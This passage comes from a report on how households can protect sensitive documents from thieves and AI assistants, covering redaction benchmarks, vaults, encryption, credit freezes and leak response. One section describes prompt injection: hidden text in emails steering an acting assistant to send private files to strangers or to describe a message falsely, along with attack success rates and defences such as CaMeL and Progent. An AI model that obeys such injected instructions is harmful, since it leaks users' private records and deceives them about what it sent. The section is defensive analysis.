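About eight months later, the researchers followed up with 16 of the participants. These participants still wanted to delete 86 percent of the files they had chosen to delete, but only one had deleted them. This small follow-up suggests that the household should delete files in the same sitting as it finds them. Participants had changed their minds about the other 14 percent, so moving doubtful files to a disconnected drive for a few months is safer than deleting them at once.

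A tool that finds sensitive files has to read them. The researchers used Google services to count identity numbers and label images, and told participants how to withdraw the tool's access afterwards. A family using a similar product should also withdraw its access afterwards, or choose one that runs entirely on the family's computer.

### How well automatic redaction works

Redaction keeps a document but removes the dangerous parts. A person can redact a handful of files by hand. The usual mistake is to draw a black box over a number but leave the number in the invisible text layer behind the picture. The National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University, has posted an account of this problem in the US Justice Department's release of the Epstein files, where readers could undo some redactions by copying and pasting. Saving the redacted page as a plain image, then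 running text recognition on it again, removes the hidden text.

The household would need software to redact hundreds of pages. Pattern matching is fast and handles email addresses and phone numbers well, but it cannot recognise a name it has never seen, as *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out. Language models do better. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on the user's own machine, found 98 percent of the personal details in a standard test. But if each page has nine identifying details and the software has a 2 percent chance of missing each one, about one page in six will still show at least one.

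Results are worse on realistic documents. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, most of them based on real ones. The score has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses private text or hides harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the best group, large commercial models with tools, averaged 0.71. On 48 documents that people also redacted, that group scored 0.81 and the people scored 0.77.

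Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as private. In one study, 85 participants agreed with the researchers on 89 percent of the details that everyone should hide, but on only 48 percent of those where the answer depends on context. A household has an easier job because it mainly wants to hide passport, tax and account numbers.

Software that hides identifying details in page images is still unreliable. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested such software on 500 page images from public business documents, with an average of almost nine names, addresses, customer numbers or similar identifiers per page. Even the best systems left at least one identifier exposed on 96.8 percent of the pages that had any.

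That figure probably overstates the danger. The test required the software to draw a box that closely matched each identifier, so a box that was much too big counted as a failure even if it hid the number completely. With looser matching, the best result was 77.5 percent. The pages were invoices, forms and letters rather than passports, whose numbers are always in the same few places. Still, Amazon's text recognition, which half of the systems used, missed almost 15 percent of the important identifiers, and software that searches the recognized text cannot redact identifiers that are missing from it.

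Removing identifying details from medical letters can also remove useful information. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), pattern matching found 57 percent of the identifying details in clinical notes, and the best tool that was not a language model found 80 percent. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 found 98 percent but also flagged 2,264 details that were not identifying. A household can tolerate such false alarms in an archive it rarely reads, but a clinic can't tolerate them when it needs to know the patient's medication.

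Automatic redaction reduces how many numbers a thief or an AI company would get, but it is not reliable enough to make a passport or tax return safe to leave in the searchable folder.

### A locked vault for the most dangerous files

Some scans are worth keeping, such as a copy of a passport in case the original is lost abroad. These can go in a vault, a separate storage area that requires another code or key and locks again after use. Chris Kanich, one of the researchers behind Aletheia, suggests services such as Microsoft's OneDrive Personal Vault for tax returns and passport copies, according to the UIC College of Engineering's *Clearing the Cloud*. The extra step is a minor inconvenience for files that people open a few times a year.

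Owners in the Aletheia study wanted extra protection for 58 percent of the files they considered both sensitive and useful, and were content to leave 39 percent as they were. Some thought their account was already secure enough, but that depends on nobody ever getting into it, and only 43 percent of participants had turned on two-factor login.

A vault helps in all four set-ups. A thief with a stolen session may be able to open the ordinary files but not the vault. A relative who knows the computer's password may not know the vault's. If the assistant has no access to the vault, hidden instructions cannot make it send anything from there. A vault protects less against infostealers, because the malware may be running when the adult opens the vault.

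Under the middle values in the worked estimate, an intruder has an 8 percent chance of misusing the records if the household uses an acting assistant. Locking the most useful files in a vault would have to cut this to 4.5 percent for the acting assistant to carry no more risk than the searchable folder does without a vault. That reduction seems achievable for new-account fraud, which relies heavily on identity documents, but less so for scams that rely on recent payments and messages.

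Moving a scan into the vault does not remove the other copies, so the adults should then delete the original photograph from the phone and its backup, and search the folder for the number itself. They should also move or redact any other file that contains it.

### Where the files live

| Place | Who can normally read the files | AI search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper in a locked drawer | People in the house with the key | No | Fire, loss, burglary |
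| Encrypted computer or drive | Anyone who can unlock it | With a model on that computer | Infostealers, loss without a backup |
| End-to-end encrypted cloud | Devices that hold the household's key | On those devices | A lost key means lost files |
| Ordinary cloud | The household and the provider | Yes | Stolen logins, provider breaches |
| Personal data store | The household, the approved apps and usually whoever runs the server | Through approved apps | A weak server or an app with too much access |

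Documents that people rarely need, such as birth certificates, are still best kept on paper, where a remote thief can't reach them. For other documents, the best place depends on who holds the encryption key.

Ordinary cloud providers encrypt files on their disks but keep the keys. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but not someone who gets into the provider's systems with permission to use the keys. With end-to-end encryption, only the customer's devices hold the key, so the provider cannot read the files it stores.

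A provider that cannot read the files cannot search them in the usual way. Building a keyword index requires the words on each page, which encryption hides. An index by meaning also requires readable text, which a model turns into embeddings, and the language model needs the passages again to write an answer. If a company's servers can find the page with a customer's passport number, they can read the number, even if the company encrypts its disks. Cryptographic methods allow some calculations on data that stays encrypted, but they are still too slow for running a large language model over a family's documents.

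One solution is to have a device at home decrypt the files, build the index and run the model, while the cloud holds only an encrypted backup. The household's documents contain about three megabytes of text, which any recent computer can index, and models that people can download now read scans well. This prevents the documents from being exposed through an AI company's breaches or data retention. However, the answers are slower or weaker, and the household needs a capable computer and somebody to keep the software up to date. A household that wants to use the system from a phone also needs to avoid leaving it open to the internet.

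Running the assistant on a home computer does not stop anything already on that computer from reading the files. Microsoft's Recall stores its screenshots on the user's machine. After criticism, Microsoft used a security chip to protect the encryption keys and moved the processing into an isolated part of the system. According to Privacy International, Beaumont's later tests still found that someone without administrator rights could get into the database. If the owner can read the files by typing a PIN, a person or program that can act as the owner may be able to read them too.

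Sealed cloud processing is a compromise between processing records at home and in the ordinary cloud. The device sends the question and the relevant passages to a server whose processor keeps them in protected memory that the server's operators cannot reach. Before sending anything, the device requests a signed statement of which software the server is running, and refuses to continue if that software is not on an approved list. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works roughly this way. If the design works, staff cannot read the records and the server keeps nothing after it answers. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and the software's publisher, and researchers have broken some protected-memory designs. A stolen login or a hidden instruction would work just as well on a sealed server, because the request would appear to come from the customer.

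Companies can also withdraw these choices. According to Privacy International, Amazon told Echo owners that they could no longer stop the speakers from sending data to its cloud, saying that its new AI features needed the cloud. Households that depend on local processing may want to check their settings again after a major update.

Solid, a personal data store project led by Tim Berners-Lee, lets each person keep data in a "pod" and decide which apps can read which parts of it. A mortgage app could read two years of income figures without receiving the tax returns. The household could also change apps without leaving a full copy of its records with each one. But whoever runs the pod can normally read the data unless the owner encrypts the files first, and an app can keep what it has already read after the owner withdraws permission. Pods would be more useful to families if more banks and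 government offices used them.

People tend to forget that end-to-end encryption can lock a family out of its own documents. If one adult handles all the paperwork and then dies or becomes seriously ill, the others may be unable to open anything. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends stating in estate documents who should have access to a person's AI conversations and how they can get the passwords. The same advice applies to document vaults. A sealed envelope with the recovery key, kept with the will, is usually enough.

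### Limiting the assistant

An assistant should get access to chosen folders rather than a whole drive, and should be able to read files but not change or send them. In the worked estimate, removing its ability to act saves the household about a dollar a year with the middle values and $99 with the high ones. The adults would then have to attach their own payslips to emails, which takes about a minute each time.

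Privacy International argues that assistants should get as little access as possible, and only for as long as they need it. The household could link the tax folder for one evening in April and then unlink it, although the assistant's memories and conversation history may keep some of what it read. The organisation also wants assistants to treat unusual requests as suspicious, such as a request to collect every message and transaction from the last three weeks. Requiring a fingerprint for such requests would slow down a thief using a stolen session and seldom bother the family.

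Masking keeps numbers out of the prompt. Software on the household's computer replaces each account number with a label such as "account A" before sending the text to the model, then restores the number when it displays the answer. The AI company never receives the number, so it cannot leak it. Masking works well for tax and card numbers, which have a fixed format, and less well for names and addresses. It does not protect against someone using the household's computer, which displays the real numbers.

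Some assistants work by looking at the user's screen, so masking has to cover images too. *WebPII* (2026) tested a detector that takes about 20 milliseconds per screen image on an ordinary processor, fast enough to run continuously. It scored 0.75 out of 1 on a detection measure, more than twice the score of the best text-based method, but it will still miss some personal information.

Deleting conversations sooner leaves fewer copies of personal information to steal. The OECD commentary suggests deleting them automatically after three months. The household could choose a shorter period, since it can ask again where the insurance policy is. It could also turn off saved memories.

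An access log can show which files somebody opened or asked about, though it does not block any route. Without one, the household could not tell whether a thief had seen one payslip or everything. The log should record the time, the device and the file names, but not the text of the answers, which would put another copy of the passport number in the log.

### Separating reading from acting

For people who want an assistant that can act, the main problem is hidden instructions. Developers first tried to make models recognise and refuse malicious text. Twelve published defences of this kind later failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Most of the defences had reported almost no successful attacks, but these attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore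 and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and argues that software outside the model should control what it can do.

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, attackers succeeded against the 2025 model 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but strangers can send messages to a mailbox all year, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk.

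Willison, who described the "lethal trifecta", also proposed a design that uses two models. Suppose an adult asks the assistant to send the latest payslip to the letting agent who emailed that morning:

1. A planning model reads only the adult's request. It writes a fixed list of steps: find the agent's email, get the reply address, attach the latest payslip, send.
2. A separate reading model goes through the email. It cannot use any tools and can only return an answer, in this case an address.
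3. Ordinary software carries out the plan using that answer.

Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, such as "also attach the tax returns", because the planning model never reads it. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that hidden text can make the reading model return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. The payslip could still go to a stranger's address.

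CaMeL, a later design, deals with this by labelling each piece of information with its source. Before sending the payslip, the software detects that the address came from an untrusted email and that the attachment is private, and it blocks the message or asks the adult. Narisetty and colleagues report that in tests on AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an assistant without the defence. No attack of the type it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much text processing, which would make it more expensive to run.

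Progent, another system, checks every action the assistant requests against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1 percent. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small, weak model on a sample of the tasks, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The assistant also completed only 27 percent of its tasks, down from 45 percent, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty's team works for a company that builds its security products on this approach, but they acknowledge that their tailored attack may have been weak.

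Several problems remain even if these designs work as intended:

- *Wrong answers.* A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, such as false payment details that the adult then types into the bank's website.
- *Tasks that depend on the message.* If the adult asks the assistant to add any meeting invitations to the calendar, text from strangers has to influence what it does.
- *Too many approvals.* Someone who has to approve twenty actions a day will soon stop reading them.
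- *Wrong labels.* If the adult saves a stranger's PDF in the household folder, the software may treat it as the family's own document.
- *Indirect leaks.* CaMeL's developers showed that information could still escape through side effects, such as whether an error occurs.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that building the two-model split into the software makes it rigid. This may explain part of the lost usefulness.

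The household can get much of the benefit without any of these systems by using two assistants. One reads the document folder but has no access to email or the web. The other handles email but cannot open the folder. The assistant that reads a stranger's message then cannot reach the tax returns in the folder, provided the two do not share an account, memories or linked apps. This is less convenient because the adults have to move information between the assistants themselves, for example by attaching a payslip to an email. The email assistant can still leak the contents of the mailbox, so the adults also need to clear out old attachments.

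If a household lets an assistant send private files, someone in the household should approve each message before it is sent. The approval screen needs to show the actual recipient and attachment, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may write a falsely reassuring description of the message.

### The choices applied to the household

| Choice | Set-ups it changes | Routes it narrows | Cost |
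|---|---|---|---|
| Keep facts and delete scans | All four | All routes to the household's own copies | A new scan when somebody needs one |
| Locked vault | All four | Stolen logins, relatives, mistakes, hidden instructions | An extra code a few times a year |
| End-to-end encryption | Folder, and an assistant that runs on the device | Breaches at the storage provider | Losing the key means losing the files |
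| Model at home | Both assistants | Breaches and retention at AI companies | Upkeep, possibly weaker answers |
| Chosen folders and masked numbers | Both assistants | Most routes through the assistant, partly | Some questions go unanswered |
| Separate email assistant | Acting assistant | Hidden instructions, mistakes | Attaching files by hand |
| Approval before sending | Acting assistant | Mistakes, hidden instructions | A few seconds each time |
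| Short retention, no memories | Both assistants | Stolen logins, provider breaches | Repeating some questions |

A reasonable arrangement for this household starts with 18 files: the nine identity documents, the seven tax returns, and the visa form and travel insurance policy that repeat a passport number. The adults keep the birth certificates only on paper, delete the other files they don't need, and lock the rest in a vault. They write the expiry dates and each year's total income in a short note so the assistant can still answer the usual questions about these files. They mask the tax numbers on payslips. The other 582 files, 97 percent of the store, stay searchable through a read-only assistant that has no access to email.

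This arrangement protects less well against a scammer impersonating the bank, because the statements stay searchable. The household could keep the current year's statements out of the folder and view them in the bank's app, so that the most recent details aren't searchable. A family that often asks the assistant about its spending may reasonably prefer the convenience of keeping them in the folder.

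### What data protection law requires of organisations

A bookkeeper, letting agent or employer has less freedom than a household. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it secure, delete it when they no longer need it, and be able to show that they comply. An organisation that sends records to an AI company for processing needs a contract limiting what that company may do with them. If an AI system is likely to create a high risk for the people in the records, the organisation must assess that risk before using it.

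The GDPR can still apply to records after the names are removed. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues note that it covers information that could reasonably be linked back to a person, which can include a policy or customer number. The same duties apply to each extra copy that an AI system makes, so a deletion policy is incomplete unless it covers the index, the prompts and the backups as well as the original files.

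Businesses uploaded customers' identity documents to IDScan's cloud, where the company kept them to check against later scans, according to Whittaker. Thieves breached IDScan, and the company did not tell Whittaker whether it had logs that would show whose records they had taken. After the breach, it restricted access to its programming interfaces, including for clients' accounts, and shut some down, which suggests that this access may have been too broad.

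McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the breach to revive debate about replacing stored images with encrypted vaults or "tokenised" records. A tokenised record replaces the document with a random reference that only a separate, better-protected system can link back to it. Many organisations could go further and keep only a note that an employee saw a valid passport on a certain date, though some, such as banks, must keep more by law.

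For the tax adviser with 500 clients, deleting old records may be the easiest place to start. Suppose 150 are former clients whose records the adviser no longer has a legal reason to keep. Deleting those records would lower the maximum possible theft from $500,000 to $350,000 without affecting current work. The adviser also needs a rule about which AI tools the staff may use. The OECD commentary cites a study of 300 tools in which 20 percent of the files people gave to chatbots contained confidential information.

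### A checklist for judging a product

Someone choosing a product for personal documents can put these questions to the company or look for the answers in its settings and privacy policy:

- Can the user limit it to particular folders, and does it work without permission to change or send files?
- Who holds the encryption keys, and on whose computers do the index and the model run?
- Does the company, or any other company whose model it uses, keep prompts, and for how long?
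- When the user deletes a file, how soon do the extracted text, index entries, memories and backups disappear?
- Does the assistant read email, web pages or shared documents in the same session as private files?
- Can it open web pages or load pictures from the internet, which could carry information out even if it cannot send email?
- Does it ask before sending anything, and does it show the real recipient and attachment?
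- Is there a log of which files the assistant opened, and can the user see it?
- Has an outside firm tested the product against attackers who knew how its defences worked?
- Can another family member recover the files if the account holder dies?

Vague answers about "bank-level security" should count against a product, because encrypted connections and disks are now standard and don't settle any of these questions. Before uploading anything real, a buyer can also test some of the claims by uploading a document for an invented person with an invented passport number, asking a few questions about it, and then deleting the file and the conversations. If the assistant can still give the number a week later, the company has not fully deleted it. If it can't, that is weaker evidence, since the company may still have a copy that the assistant cannot reach.

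## Making stolen records useless and responding to a leak

Once a thief has copied the household's folder, nobody can get the copy back, but the adults can make it less useful by blocking what the thief would do with it, such as applying for a credit card or filing a tax return. These protections work equally well whether the records came from the folder, IDScan or a former employer, so the adults don't need to wait for a leak to set them up.

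### What each protection blocks

| Protection | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Credit freeze | Stops most new credit in the victim's name | Existing accounts, tax and medical fraud |
| Fraud alert | Makes lenders check an applicant's identity more carefully | The same, plus careless lenders |
| Tax-filing PIN | Blocks false US federal returns filed online | All other fraud |
| Passkey | Makes a stolen password useless | Stolen sessions, weak account recovery |
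| Transaction alerts | Report payments from existing accounts | Accounts the victim doesn't know about |
| Cifas protective registration (UK) | Prompts member organisations to make extra checks | Organisations outside Cifas |
| Credit monitoring | Reports new entries on a credit file | Anything that never reaches the file |

None of these stops a victim from sending money to a caller who quotes last month's mortgage payment. The best defence is to hang up and call the number on the back of the bank card.

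A credit freeze works because most lenders won't approve an application without seeing the applicant's credit file. The three main US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep separate files, so a person has to freeze all three. Freezes have been free since 2018, and the person can lift them for a few days when they want to borrow.

Under a fraud alert, the credit file stays open, but lenders are supposed to confirm who is applying. The basic alert lasts a year. An extended alert lasts seven years and requires lenders to contact the person by a method the person has chosen, usually phone. Only people who can show a police report or an official identity theft report can get an extended alert. An alert suits someone who is applying for a mortgage and doesn't want to keep lifting a freeze, but it offers little protection if the thief has taken over the victim's phone number.

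People in the UK have no right to a credit freeze. The closest substitute is protective registration with Cifas, which puts a warning against a person's name in the fraud database that its members search. The person pays a fee, the warning lasts two years, and their own applications may take longer.

The US tax agency, the IRS, offers a six-digit number called an Identity Protection PIN. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Protect Yourself From Tax-Related Identity Theft* (2026), the IRS rejects any online return that lacks the PIN and examines paper returns without it more closely. The PIN changes every year, so a thief can't use one from an old letter in the household's folder, but this year's letter should stay out of the folder.

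The IRS also has filters that look for suspicious returns. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general, found that the filters stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2024 and most of 2025. About half of the returns they selected were legitimate. A PIN is still worth having, because when a false return gets past the filters, the victim waits about 18 months for the IRS to resolve the case.

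A passkey replaces a password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys, one held by the website and the other kept on the user's devices. At each login the website sends a random number, the device signs it with its key, and the website checks the signature. The device will only sign for the real website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. No document in the household's folder would help a thief pass this check. However, many websites let people who have lost a passkey log in through an emailed link, which a thief with access to the mailbox could use. An infostealer can also copy a session after the user has logged in.

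Transaction alerts and credit monitoring only detect fraud. A bank alert can arrive within seconds, in time for the customer to block a card or report a transfer before the legal deadlines pass. Credit monitoring is slower, because a new account usually appears on the credit file after the lender has approved it. Companies often offer free monitoring after a breach, but for a limited time. In 2015, the health insurer Anthem offered two years of it to people whose Social Security numbers had been stolen by hackers, although people keep those numbers for life.

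### Why few people use them

In *Does Experience Matter?*, Blascak and Toh (2026) examined a sample of about 12 million Equifax credit files from before and after the company's 2017 breach, which exposed the details of 147 million Americans. The share with an active freeze rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent. Even among people who had previously filed an extended fraud alert, a sign of serious fraud, the share reached only 6.4 percent.

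Surveys give higher figures. International Business Times' *Americans Spent $1.4 Billion On Credit Freezes After Equifax Breach* reports that nearly 20 percent of 1,000 adults surveyed said they had frozen their credit after the breach. Some respondents may have confused a freeze with credit monitoring. The credit files are better evidence, although they leave out people who froze only their Experian or TransUnion files.

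*Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) cites a survey in which 88 percent of breach victims said they had changed their passwords. But in an Identity Theft Resource Center survey of 1,050 adults, only 3 percent had frozen their credit after a breach notice, although more than three-quarters said they knew how freezes worked.

Tax PINs are also uncommon. The Taxpayer Advocate Service says 10.4 million people had obtained one by July 2024, and TIGTA says the IRS issued 7 million in 2025. Taxpayers filed 163.5 million returns in 2024, so at most about 4 to 6 percent of returns had a PIN.

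Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018), in *I've Got Nothing to Lose*, interviewed 24 people after the Equifax breach. Nineteen knew about the breach, but more than half of the 24 had done nothing to protect themselves. The researchers attributed this to the cost of the protections, people's optimism that they wouldn't become victims, and their tendency to act only after harm occurs. Many people had to pay for a credit freeze at the time, but that is no longer the case.

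Blascak and Toh describe the decision with a simple rule. A person takes a precaution if

*τx* > *c*,

where *x* is the loss the person expects, including the effect of fear, *τ* is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and *c* is its cost in money and effort.

Figures from earlier in this report can be used to estimate whether credit freezes are worth the time. Suppose that placing three freezes takes an adult half an hour, worth $15 at $30 an hour. The average victim of new-account fraud loses $175 of their own money, and four hours spent sorting out the problem would bring the total to $295. In an ordinary year, about 0.3 percent of people suffer new-account fraud and no other identity theft. If the freezes prevented all of it, the benefit would be about 90 cents a year and would take 17 years to match the $15 cost. After someone has broken into the household's searchable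 folder, the estimated chance of misuse is 5 percent. If all of that misuse were new-account fraud, the benefit would rise to about $15, which equals the cost.

So doing nothing in an ordinary year is not foolish, though the calculation leaves out distress and the small chance of a very bad case. It also leaves out the lender's losses. The lender bears most of the loss, so it gains more from a freeze than the customer who places it.

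Blascak and Toh found that people in states where the Anthem breach had exposed many residents were about 30 percent more likely than others to place a credit freeze after the Equifax breach. They suggest that the earlier breach had taught people how freezes work. If so, notices that make a freeze easier to place may work better than notices that stress the danger. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Don't Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026), 80 percent of American adults had received at least one breach notice in the previous 12 months.

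Freezing credit files did not damage anyone's credit score in Blascak and Toh's data, although people who froze their files opened fewer accounts. The study did not measure how much fraud the freezes prevented.

### Proof that a thief cannot copy

All these protections leave the work to the victim. If institutions stopped accepting copied documents and identification numbers as proof of identity, a stolen folder would be much less useful for opening accounts. *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered* (2018) argues that institutions have little reason to change, because stricter checks drive away customers while much of the cost of identity theft falls on other people.

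A verifiable credential is a digitally signed proof of a fact that its holder can show without handing over a copy of a document. A mobile driving licence is one example. Suppose one of the adults has to prove to a shop that they are over 18. With selective disclosure, which lets the holder show some facts and hide the rest, a common method works like this:

1. The licensing agency lists each fact separately, such as name, date of birth, address and "over 18". It adds a long random number to each and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that cannot be reversed.
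2. The agency signs the list of fingerprints, together with a public key belonging to the adult's phone, and sends everything to the phone.
3. The phone gives the shop the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number for that fact only.
4. The shop calculates the fingerprint for "over 18", finds it on the list and checks the agency's signature.
5. The shop sends a new random number, and the phone signs it to show that the credential belongs to that phone.

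The random numbers in the first step keep the other facts secret. Without them, the shop could calculate the fingerprint of each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which one matched the fingerprint of the customer's date of birth.

A thief who broke into the shop's records would learn that a customer was over 18 but could not reuse the phone's signature, because the next shop would send a different random number. The cannabis shop that scanned Zach Edwards's driving licence for IDScan's system also needed only proof of age.

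The signed list looks the same each time, so two shops could compare their records and see that they had served the same customer. A wallet app can avoid this by collecting a batch of credentials and using each one once. Zero-knowledge proofs, a newer kind of cryptography, let the phone prove that it has a valid credential without showing the signature.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer at least one wallet app by 24 December 2026. The app will hold digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one. On 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the launch would probably come in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital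 identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Both reports could be right, since an app can be in use before it is certified and the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

Germany plans to introduce its wallet gradually from 2027, according to the German EUDI Wallet project's *Frequently asked questions*. Banks and public services will have to accept the wallets by mid-2027, Biometric Update reports. Even then, a thief with a passport scan can use it at any institution that still accepts scans.

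The wallet is also only as secure as the identity check used to issue it. A thief who used the household's documents and a faked face to get a wallet in one adult's name would then have stronger proof of identity than the documents alone provide. Switzerland postponed its electronic identity, the e-ID, in June 2026, citing developments in AI (Swiss government's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026)). Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* reports that the government wants to improve deepfake detection and make it harder for malware to get onto people's devices.

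### The case against digital identity

Digital rights groups warn that the EU wallet could make people easier to track and that its safeguards are not ready, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Shops can track people by comparing signatures, and the government could learn where people use their documents if a shop has to contact the issuer each time to confirm that a credential is still valid. Good design can prevent both kinds of tracking, but users can't easily check whether it has.

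People without a suitable phone may lose out. The EU wallet will be optional, but that will be little help to someone whose bank has closed its branches and made every other identity check slow.

The objection that seems hardest to fix with cryptography is that services will ask for identity more often once asking is easy. Few websites would demand a passport scan from every visitor, because many would leave, but a one-tap request would drive away far fewer. Selective disclosure limits what each service learns only if the service asks for "over 18" rather than a name and date of birth. Biometric Update reports that Switzerland's federal auditors want the e-ID's official registry to show which requests for data are legitimate. That would protect people better than a consent screen, which many will accept without reading.

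Digital credentials also won't delete the documents already in storage. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Popular AI and Geudens, 2026) blames the rules that make financial companies identify their customers and keep the records for five years after the relationship ends. It cites the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where criminals bribed support staff in 2025 and obtained images of customers' identity documents. The article is an opinion piece against these rules, but it concedes that neither EU nor US law requires a passport scan in every case. A bank could therefore meet some of its duties by keeping a signed credential, which would be much less useful to a thief than a scan.

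### Replacing lifelong numbers

Palakodety proposes replacing the Social Security number with a system in which each organisation gets a different number for the same person. Proof of age on a phone, by contrast, leaves the Social Security number on payslips and tax returns.

Each person's device would generate a large set of identifiers, hash them in pairs, and keep hashing the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remained. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, it takes only ten fingerprints to show that one identifier belongs to a set of 1,024.

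A coordinator, such as a government agency, would receive only the final fingerprint and publish one list of approved fingerprints and another of cancelled ones. When a bank asked for an identifier, the person would supply one along with a zero-knowledge proof that it belonged to somebody on the approved list and not on the cancelled one. The bank would not learn which entry was the person's.

Palakodety acknowledges that the proofs need a capable device, so a plain plastic card could not produce them. He also acknowledges that people would have to look after a secret key and that the full benefit arrives only when every service has switched. The suggested migration path could derive new identifiers from existing numbers. If a device used only the old Social Security number, anyone with the household's tax returns could generate the same identifiers, so the method would also need a new secret.

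Some institutions need to match records. A tax office, for example, compares the income that an employer and a bank report for the same person. It could not do this with unrelated identifiers unless the system included a way to link them. Palakodety says that such audit rules would need formal definitions but does not supply them. The coordinator would also have to decide who gets onto the approved list, which brings back the original problem of checking identity. The proposal would limit the damage from future breaches, but the household's seven old tax returns would still show the old numbers.

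### After a leak

Suppose one of the adults notices a sign-in from another country to the cloud account that holds all 600 documents and is linked to an assistant. The order of the response matters because a thief who still controls the mailbox can undo most of the other steps. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's 2026 data, 158 people had suffered both account takeover and new-account fraud, and the center's report describes how each can lead to the other.

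**The first hour** is for closing access:

1. Use a device that is probably clean, such as the other adult's phone. If an infostealer took the password, it can take the new one too.
2. Secure the mailbox first, then the phone account, the cloud account and the assistant. Change each password, add a passkey where possible, and remove any unfamiliar recovery address or mail-forwarding rule.
3. Sign out of all sessions, because changing a password does not always end them.
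4. Disconnect the assistant from its linked apps and cancel shared links.
5. Save the sign-in history, the access log and the assistant's conversations before deleting anything.

If money is moving, calling the bank comes before all of this.

**On the first day**, the adults use their inventory to list what the thief could have taken. If the log shows that the thief opened only two payslips, they list only those. Without a log, they should assume the thief has everything, including identity documents for all three people and tax returns with all three Social Security numbers.

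The adults then freeze their own files at the three bureaus, six freezes in all, and request tax PINs through their IRS online accounts, which show the PIN immediately. They also ask their banks for new account numbers and turn on transaction alerts.

IdentityTheft.gov, the FTC's recovery website, lists steps for each type of exposed information. If someone has already misused the details, the site also creates an official identity theft report and a recovery plan. An extended fraud alert requires such a report. The household has no misuse to report yet, so it can use freezes and one-year alerts but not an extended alert. Filing a false report can be a crime. In the UK, the household would tell its banks, apply for Cifas protective registration and report any fraud to Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud. People in Scotland report fraud to the police.

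**In the first week**, the adults deal with the child's records, which take longer. A parent can freeze the credit file of a child under 16, and a credit bureau will create a file if none exists. This usually means posting copies of the child's birth certificate and the parent's identity document to all three bureaus, which creates more copies of the records the household is trying to protect. The parents can get the child a tax PIN through a form or an appointment. The form is open to couples with an income below $168,000 and takes four to six weeks, while an appointment usually produces a PIN within three weeks. Once the child has a PIN, nobody can claim the child as a dependant on an online return without it.

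The adults also replace what they can, such as insurance member numbers and, where the state allows it, driving licence numbers. Replacing a passport is less urgent, because an institution that accepts a picture of one may not check whether the number is still valid. The adults warn their accountant, both employers' payroll offices and any relatives whose documents were in the folder. A thief with a payslip could ask payroll to send the next salary to a different account.

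**Over the next year**, the household watches the details it cannot change:

- *Credit files.* US residents can check all three for free, and new accounts or unfamiliar addresses are a warning sign.
- *Tax.* All three people need new PINs each January, and filing early leaves a thief less time. Victims of tax identity theft were waiting nearly 20 months on average in 2026, according to The Center Square, slightly longer than the auditors' figure.
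- *Insurance statements.* Treatment that nobody in the family received may be medical identity theft.
- *Earnings records.* Wages under the child's Social Security number would show that somebody is using it to work.
- *Expiry dates.* One-year fraud alerts and free monitoring run out, while freezes stay in place until somebody lifts them.

The child's credit freeze should stay in place until the child needs credit. The adults should keep the bureaus' letters on paper and explain the freeze to the child before the child first applies for a loan or credit card, because a lender might refuse the application while the freeze is in place.
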